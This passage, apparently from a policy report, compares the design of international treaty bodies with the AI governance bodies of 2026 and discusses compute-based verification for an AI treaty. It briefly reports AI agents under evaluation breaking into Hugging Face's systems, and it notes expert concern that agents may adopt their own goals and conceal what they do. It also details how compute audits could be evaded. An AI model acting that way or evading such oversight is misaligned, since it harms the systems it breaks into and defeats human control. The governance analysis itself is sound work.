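**Enforcement.** The most effective penalties restricted trade or traffic and did little harm to the countries imposing them. Regulators who restrict a foreign airline protect their own passengers, and the ban on trade in CFCs shielded members' firms from cheaper rivals. The destruction of chemical stockpiles fits this pattern least well. The United States and Russia faced no penalty for running late, yet both finished. Both already wanted to get rid of the weapons, so they needed time and money more than the threat of penalties.

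Formal dispute settlement procedures show little connection with influence. ICAO's tribunal has ruled on the merits once since 1947, and the Bureau for Informatics failed despite having an arbitration clause. The World Trade Organization is the exception, with more than 600 disputes. A government that brings a trade case has exporters at home urging it on, while a government that suspects a neighbour of hiding nerve gas rarely has similar pressure at home.

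The number of staff a body needs depends on its task. Inspecting factories takes hundreds of people, while collecting yearly figures takes about twenty. A larger staff does not necessarily bring more influence, since the Bureau for Informatics had five times as many people as the ozone office but was not more influential.

Exit terms also show little connection to effectiveness. The weapons treaties have the shortest notice periods and have kept nearly all their members, while the Bureau made leaving slow and expensive and still lost the three members that funded it. The Universal Postal Union is the exception, because its one-year notice period gave governments time to reach a deal that kept the United States in.

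### Great-power interest

A sceptic could explain most of the table without mentioning design. If the most powerful states want a body to succeed, they will give it strong rules and also make sure it gets results, so the rules themselves may add nothing.

The nuclear case supports the sceptic's doubts about how far design explains the difference. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) summarizes research arguing that the superpowers colluded to create the Non-Proliferation Treaty and coerced other states into joining, though other scholars have shown that some of those states won concessions for signing. The ozone treaty also suited the United States, which expected to gain even if it acted alone. None of the three closed technology bodies had firm American support.

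Testing this requires cases where great-power interest changed but the design didn't, or the reverse. In North Korea's case, the interest changed. The safeguards, the exit clause and the Security Council's voting rules were the same in 1993, when American diplomacy led to a freeze, and in 2003, when the Council did nothing. The test ban treaty also shows how little a good design can do alone, since its monitoring works but several major powers have not ratified it.

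Other cases suggest that design does matter. The same governments wrote both sets of tanker rules, yet owners obeyed the equipment rules while crews ignored the discharge rules. In aviation, the balance of power hardly changed between 1998 and 2000, but ICAO's audits became compulsory, and the organization went on to audit states that had never volunteered.

Both explanations can be right. Suppose weak rules expose a cheat 10% of the time and strong rules 60%. If powerful governments punish 80% of the cheats they know about, strong rules raise the risk of punishment from 8% to 48%. If they punish only 10%, strong rules raise it from 1% to 6%. Design will therefore appear to matter a great deal in one period and little in another, and a study that averages the two will find a modest effect at best.

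Drafters can also influence the second number. A Security Council sanction needs the five permanent members to agree, or at least not object, while a port inspector can detain a ship without anyone's approval. I think great-power interest explains most of the difference among the weapons bodies, and design explains much more where regulators, ports or customs officers can impose the penalty themselves.

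Domestic politics matters too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's argument that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest can make arms agreements possible. Syria's cooperation with chemical inspectors after Assad fell is at least consistent with that argument.

### Unable to comply, or unwilling

Scholars have long disagreed about enforcement. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that no data could prove this, since there is no clear way to weigh, in their example, Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules rather than spend time and effort rethinking every decision, and most states feel some duty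 to obey the law.

If so, most apparent breaches have innocent causes. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or skill to comply, or the change may take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The remedies in such cases are aid, openness and discussion. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a motorway where the police accept that the average driver goes ten miles an hour over the limit. The aim is to keep violations at a level the system can tolerate.

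Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They describe a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestra makes no more mistakes than a rival district's, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that her orchestra now plays easier pieces.

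This is the selection problem, so Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by how much change it demands, which they call its "depth". They model two countries that each begin with a 100% tariff and can punish cheating by suspending the deal. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. Even a threat to suspend it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

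The evidence from Downs and colleagues is strongest on arms control and trade. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. World trade rules became much more demanding in the 1990s, and governments strengthened the penalties at the same time. Downs and colleagues concede that three later arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, but argue that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than the cuts suggest.

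Among the cases here, Chayes and Chayes's managerial view best explains Russia's late CFC phase-out and India's shortage of aviation inspectors. No technical assistance would have stopped the deliberate breaches: the Soviet germ programme, North Korea's hidden plutonium and Assad's chlorine attacks. It seems to me that the managerial view holds when a state has little to gain from cheating, and that Downs and colleagues are right about cases where it has more to gain.

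They were less right about ozone. In 1996 they called the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. That was a fair doubt about the first limits, but it is much harder to sustain now that developing countries have also given up CFCs. The treaty's later success doesn't count against their main argument, though, because the treaty includes trade penalties.

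### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that for many weapons no combination of help and penalties would give governments a deeper treaty, though both camps assume the right one would. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an enemy plan an attack, so sometimes no agreement can be transparent enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

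Their model can be simplified by leaving out the discount for delay. A state has a chance *s* of succeeding if it secretly tries to arm. If the attempt fails, inspectors detect it with probability *d*. Exposure costs the state the rewards of the deal, *R*, and success becomes obvious at once, so it costs the same. Arming costs *k* and the new weapon is worth *G*. The state keeps its promise if

(*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)) × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

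Let *s* be 0.2, *R* be 10 and *k* be 1. If the weapon is worth 30, inspectors must catch at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If it is worth 40, they must catch at least 62.5%. Suppose that inspections that catch more than half would reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal can then control the weapon worth 30, with any detection rate from 37.5% to 50%, but no rate works for the weapon worth 40.

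Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking example. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. On this account, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after giving up its programmes because openness could have got its leader killed, and Washington wrongly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had them.

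Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a country can't easily hide a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how few weapons it had and so weaken its promises to France. Watching from outside was good enough for governments to sign the naval limits, but not to catch cheating reliably. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. One Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced.

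Drafting can still help in some cases. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept the same terms at home. The two countries' 1987 treaty allowed continuous inspection at only one production site on each side, and American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a legal one. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. So a deal that looks impossible may become possible with a better instrument, and officials who dislike a treaty have an incentive to exaggerate the danger of inspections.

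The trade-off still explains much about Iran. The 2015 agreement provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran would probably have refused a deal that covered the bases, since inspections could have revealed targets for an attack. The 2025 bombing made that fear harder to dismiss.

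### Telling military from civilian uses

To find which technologies make the trade-off severe, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 kinds of weapon technology by whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and by how widely armies and the economy use it. If the two versions look alike, a treaty needs intrusive inspection, which exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used. Where both conditions hold, they find what they call a "dead zone", in which nearly every attempt at arms control has failed.

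Civilian and military enrichment look alike, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and most of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors, but they raised no concern about broader military secrets. This limited exposure better explains why states accepted the IAEA's inspectors than any clause in its statute does.

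Chemical weapons are a specialized part of an army, but the chemical industry supplies almost everything. Inspections therefore put commercial secrets at risk, and negotiators dealt with this through managed access. Biotechnology has been in the dead zone since 1953, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Germs are microscopic, much of the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and biology now reaches into medicine, farming and industry. They count the biological weapons ban as the only treaty in the zone, and consider it flawed because nobody could verify it.

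This accounts for much of the contrast between the two weapons bans, though Vaynman and Volpe knew how each negotiation had ended when they classified the technologies. Other explanations can also fit the same events. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Both changes happened in the same years, so the record can't separate their effects. The dead zone is an argument against routine laboratory inspections, not against the investigation team that the biological ban lacks.

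### What governments can add later

Several of the most effective features were not in the original texts. The IAEA gained wider access after Iraq, ICAO's audits became compulsory 54 years after its founding treaty, and the ozone treaty got its fund in 1990. Chayes and Chayes see this as normal, because governments often begin with a weak agreement that many can accept and tighten it as they gain experience. Sometimes they don't need a new text, as when the International Monetary Fund settled whether it could attach economic conditions to its loans by interpreting its founding agreement.

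States have usually added these design features after a shock, such as an air crash, a gas attack or the discovery of a secret bomb programme. But a shock isn't enough by itself. The biological weapons protocol failed even after the Soviet germ programme was exposed.

Some features are nearly fixed once a body is founded. Governments can hardly remove a veto, shorten the test ban's list of 44 states or lengthen a notice period without the consent of those who benefit from them. The right to open an investigation, which the chemical weapons treaty leaves to states, is similarly hard to change.

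A power added late can also end up binding only some of a treaty's members. The chemical weapons treaty included the right to demand a challenge inspection from the beginning, so that right applies to all 193 members. The IAEA's Additional Protocol came 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and binds only the states that accept it, and about a quarter have not. The ozone treaty avoids this problem for chemicals it already covers, because a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits for everyone. That rule would have been very hard to add later, because every government losing its veto would have had to agree.

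## International AI bodies at the end of 2026

Governments have created several international bodies and treaties on AI since 2024. None of them can enter a laboratory, demand a model for testing or penalize a state that breaks a promise. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries suggested creating a body with some of these powers, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

### The UN's scientific panel

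In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular subjects. They assess existing research and have no right to test models or see company records. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raises the question of how the panel will treat technology with both civilian and military uses, a category that includes most capable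 models.

The panel has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General must support it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if the UN discloses them. Chatham House reports concerns that money from technology firms could compromise the panel's independence. Voluntary funding is also unreliable, as the shortfall in the UN's technology fund after 1979 showed.

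The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel first met in March and published its first report on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

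The panel's own schedule illustrates this dilemma. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Its next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the trend continues, AI will be able to handle tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as complex by then (2 to the power of 10/7 and of 10/4).

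Briefs are the panel's best answer to this problem. The first, on 21 September, concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system. The experts thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control.

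In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's first report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it, and that governments may copy this definition into policy. The concern is reasonable, since lawmakers do borrow definitions. But Salvaggio also quotes a passage of the report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, so the panel did recognize human responsibility.

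### What the Global Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The two diplomats who chaired that session counted more than 3,000 participants, and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at over 4,200, from nearly 170 states.

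The main product was a non-binding 18-page summary, which the two chairs published on 8 September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it describes four areas of "emerging convergence", including that AI holds promise for development and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills shapes who benefits. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that child protection was also a prominent recurring theme.

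Governments agreed much less about what to do. Legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! compared the governments' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main alliance of developing countries did not mention human rights. The scholars also found very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. They think universal access to the technology is the only theme that could produce commitments.

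The chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have a harder task. They come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These will inform a review in September 2027, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

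### The climate panel as a comparison

Chatham House notes that both critics and supporters call the AI panel an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IPCC is the best-known body that tries to influence governments through assessment alone. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. It has a small secretariat in Geneva, and hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay. It does no original research and can't tell any government what to do.

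The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments the scientific basis for the climate treaty they signed two years later. The IPCC's clearest influence came from its 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which found that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. Britain wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law the next year, and many other governments have since adopted similar targets.

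The selection problem applies here too. Governments requested the 2018 IPCC report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, so some of them were already looking for a target. The IPCC has changed what governments say and promise, and in some countries what they do, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

The ozone treaty's expert panels had more effect per report because they advised a body that could act on their findings, as it did when it set the CFC deadline. The AI panel reports to a Dialogue that can't adopt rules, so it resembles the IPCC more than the ozone panels.

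Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The AI panel's resolution gives governments no such vote. This let the experts write their first report in about three months, but it also makes it easier for a government to dismiss a finding it dislikes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues that such panels fade when they lose the balance between scientific freedom and political support.

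Speed also makes mistakes more likely. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When the error became public in early 2010, it damaged the IPCC's reputation, and an outside review led to stricter procedures.

The AI panel can fairly be judged on whether its findings are accurate, whether its briefs appear while governments can still use them, and whether officials from rival countries cite them. Expecting it to have changed what AI companies do within a year of its creation would be unfair. The September brief was timely, appearing within about two months of the incident, while world leaders were in New York. The panel's right to disclose and explain what others have found depends on companies or outside investigators publishing something.

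### Bodies that test AI or write testing standards

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Each has a government office that studies or tests advanced AI. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The network has no treaty, budget or inspectors of its own, and China is not a member.

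The network's members have run joint exercises in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. This is closer to verification than anything the UN bodies do. But the institutes see unreleased models mainly because companies agree to show them, and a company that refused would break no international rule. The network also has no power to act on a bad result.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, works on standards for testing AI, among many other things. Governments and companies draft the standards together, and they are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. From 2018 to 2023, ITU and the World Health Organization ran a group that worked on ways to compare medical AI systems using the same test data. ITU also hosts political meetings. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar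 and Bouverot, 2025) summarizes a one-day meeting that ITU organized with 53 UN entities.

Testing standards matter because two honest laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 3% of prompts, and a rule allows no more than 2%. A laboratory that tries 200 prompts would find six dangerous answers on average, but more than a quarter of the time it would, by chance, find four or fewer and wrongly pass the model. With 2,000 prompts, it would wrongly pass the model less than 1% of the time. A useful standard therefore has to set the number of prompts and how to choose them, as well as the limit.

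Koremenos and colleagues argue that technical standards usually need no enforcement, but safety tests may need it, because a company could save time and money by skipping them.

### Two treaties, one from Strasbourg and one from Shanghai

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and Britain signed in 2024. The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The signatories also include Canada, Japan and Israel, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

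The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count toward those three. This condition is much easier to meet than the nuclear test ban treaty's, which requires ratification by all 44 listed countries, and no single country can block the AI treaty from taking effect.

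The exemptions are a bigger weakness. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. The Hugging Face incident showed that some of the danger arises while a company is still evaluating its agents. Parties may also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. GPPi, a Berlin think tank that studied the negotiations, describes these trade-offs as concessions made to reach consensus.

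Once the treaty is in force, parties will report on their own conduct to a conference of all the parties. This arrangement resembles the human rights committees whose results were disappointing in the 2022 study of treaties. A party may leave with about three months' notice.

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) records that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and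 the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty.

WAICO's main purpose is to spread AI rather than restrain it. It will train officials, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and coordinate standards, all in the civilian field. The defunct Bureau for Informatics had a similar purpose, but WAICO, unlike the Bureau, was founded by a leading producer of the technology. That could make its services worth having, but SESEC asks whether members will simply end up adopting Chinese standards.

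The agreement creates only a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). Members pay dues according to the Universal Postal Union's system of contribution classes, and companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided two-thirds of members are present. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote could carry a decision, though this could happen only if two members attended and one abstained. If all 37 signatories became members, 25 would have to attend and 17 votes would be enough. The low threshold would be dangerous if the treaty required sacrifices, but so far it requires little beyond dues.

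### The proposals of September 2026

On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want mandatory tests of frontier AI before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

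This is the first of the current proposals to include verification. But the text asks governments only to "consider" the body, so *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) slightly overstates it as a call for binding oversight. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

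Without the two countries whose companies lead the field, the signatories could not inspect most of the leading laboratories. They could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as American and European regulators do with foreign airlines. Exclusion would be a substantial threat if the whole EU enforced the conditions, since few companies would want to give up so many customers.

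Four days later Singapore's foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that governments should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields. He thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common legal framework.

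A framework convention sets out principles and a schedule of meetings and leaves binding limits to later agreements. This worked quickly for ozone, where a binding protocol followed the framework two and a half years later. Governments signed the climate framework in 1992, but the first binding limits took effect only in 2005. AI looks more like the climate case, because the costs are large and the strongest countries disagree. If its framework took as long, binding limits on AI would take effect in about 2040.

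### The United States and China

The United States prefers national rules and agreements with chosen partners. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The US vote against the panel's membership followed from that position.

The American objection has some merit. American companies would bear much of the cost of international limits, while each member of a UN body would have one vote. The United States made a similar, reasonable complaint about postal fees. But voting rules and the division of costs can be negotiated, and the objection doesn't show that American rules alone could deal with a dangerous Chinese model.

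China supports a larger role for the UN, and President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to developing countries, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. China has also long promoted national sovereignty and non-interference in technology policy, according to Chatham House. Those principles are compatible with training programmes but hard to reconcile with foreign inspections. Neither government has accepted the kind of checks that the 21 countries suggested, though they give different reasons.

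US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Garekar described efforts in September 2026 to set up a new dialogue as "nascent". Trump and Xi were meeting that week, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had already described the two countries as drifting apart. These talks may matter more than any of the bodies above, since the NPT became possible only once the superpowers shared an interest.

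### The missing features

The table describes the existing AI bodies by the design features used for the older ones.

| Body | Verification | Enforcement | Dispute settlement | Staff and money | Joining and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None; reviews existing research | None | None | UN staff, existing resources, donations | Experts appointed for 3 years |
| Global Dialogue | None | None | None | Same | Open to all states; nothing to leave |
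| Network of AI institutes | Joint tests, by agreement | None | None | Members' own staff | Informal |
| Council of Europe treaty | Parties' own reports, once in force | None | Negotiation | Council of Europe staff | 5 ratifications; about 3 months' notice |
| WAICO | None | None | No tribunal | Secretariat in Shanghai; dues and gifts | 3 ratifications; 1 year's notice |
| ITU standards | None | None, unless national law adds it | None for standards | Permanent staff in Geneva | 194 members; 1 year's notice |

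The enforcement column is the emptiest, and the verification column has little beyond the institutes' voluntary tests. Some of these gaps are appropriate, since a scientific panel or a two-day meeting doesn't need sanctions or a tribunal. The gap in verification is more serious, because governments can't enforce a limit on AI if they can't tell who has exceeded it.

Membership is also a problem. The United States belongs to the network of institutes and has signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but China has joined neither. China leads WAICO, which the United States has not joined. The only bodies in the table that include both countries are the UN bodies and the ITU, which have no authority over either country's laboratories.

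## What an AI safety body would need

None of today's international AI bodies can check what a laboratory is doing, and the record of older bodies suggests that an AI safety body would need this power first. Nuclear inspectors start with uranium, which they can weigh, but a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in hours. Inspectors who arrived after training had finished would have nothing to seal or destroy, so they would have to start earlier, by checking the compute (processing power) used for training.

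*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its proposed institutions on compute. Training the most capable models takes large buildings, a great deal of electricity and advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 makers each. Belfield notes that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute.

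### What inspectors could check

A register of chips is the easiest check to understand. Each advanced chip would have a serial number and a recorded owner, and inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If a country had moved 29,000 of its million registered chips to a hidden site, about 100 random checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The register would not help with chips that smugglers moved before it existed, or with chips that a country makes itself and never declares.

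Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw so much power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-based checks by how close they are to use and lists crude power monitoring as ready. But inspectors can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, from power readings alone, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

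Companies that rent out computing power already keep more detailed records for billing, such as how many chips a customer used and how they were connected. Software has recognized AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but only in settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. At that accuracy, if 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, the software would find 19 and wrongly flag about 49 others. A customer can also split a job between several providers, each of which sees only its own part.

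The most ambitious check is a meter inside the chip. In one design, thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless it receives a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a percent of the transistors on a leading chip. Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the world's chips have the meters. If work began now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Current chips count their own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

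Ansari concludes that the checks a treaty would need most are the least developed. He or she suggests that these checks need only reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do, rather than prevent it. This standard is sensible because a broken seal gives other governments a reason to ask questions.

Auditing could start sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that each AI company log every job it runs, including the chip-hours, the person responsible and the code or data involved. The company would sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% during a slowdown.

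Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not withstand a determined cheat, who could rent compute elsewhere or mislabel research. They think extra safeguards could keep the error around 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. Auditors could therefore confirm a drastic slowdown but not a slight one.

Reports from insiders are the cheapest way to detect violations, and they have worked well in other fields. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant. Many people would know about a large secret training run. A treaty could let them report it directly to the international body and require governments to protect their jobs, but informants take the greatest risks in the countries where inspectors most need them.

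### The threshold problem

An inspectorate needs a threshold for deciding which models to inspect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6*ᵗ* after *t* years. The table shows how this affects inspection, assuming a 100-day training run on chips that average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

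| Time since the rule | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power | Random checks, among a million registered chips, to have a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | About 100 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts | About 620 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1 megawatt | About 3,700 |

After two years, a training run that once filled a large data centre would draw about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Audits would have the same problem as accounting in a plutonium plant, where a small percentage error in a large total can hide a significant amount. If a company with 100,000 chips can't account for 1% of its chip-hours, the gap equals 1,000 chips working full time, more than the 800 that the secret run would need.

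The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is already failing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. At a rate of sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction would keep the threshold useful for about 15 more months.

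Others want to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's to 10²⁶, since the leading companies' training runs have been doubling in size about every six months. A threshold meant to slow those companies should rise with the largest runs, while one meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading has to fall as that ability takes less compute to develop.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the year's models and that the strongest may have used more. He roughly estimated that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, newer methods would cut that to about 10²⁶. A third user thought the news made secret projects easier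 and would shorten any pause. Nesov's point is fair, but the threefold saving he estimates, within a year, supports the worry that any compute threshold will soon be out of date.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the compute threshold, lowering it whenever a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests using less compute. The ozone treaty shows that members will accept quick changes of this kind, but its adjustments bind only after six months, and by then efficiency would have improved about 2.4 times. It would be safer for the threshold to fall automatically, by 14% a month at the assumed rate, unless members voted to hold it. If they could not agree, the threshold would keep falling instead of becoming outdated. But within a few years it would cover universities and small companies,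 and inspectors could not visit them all.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss instead. This loss measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, so it falls as the model improves. Companies would agree not to go below a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks ability better than compute does, but it doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Outsiders can't measure it without the company's help. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

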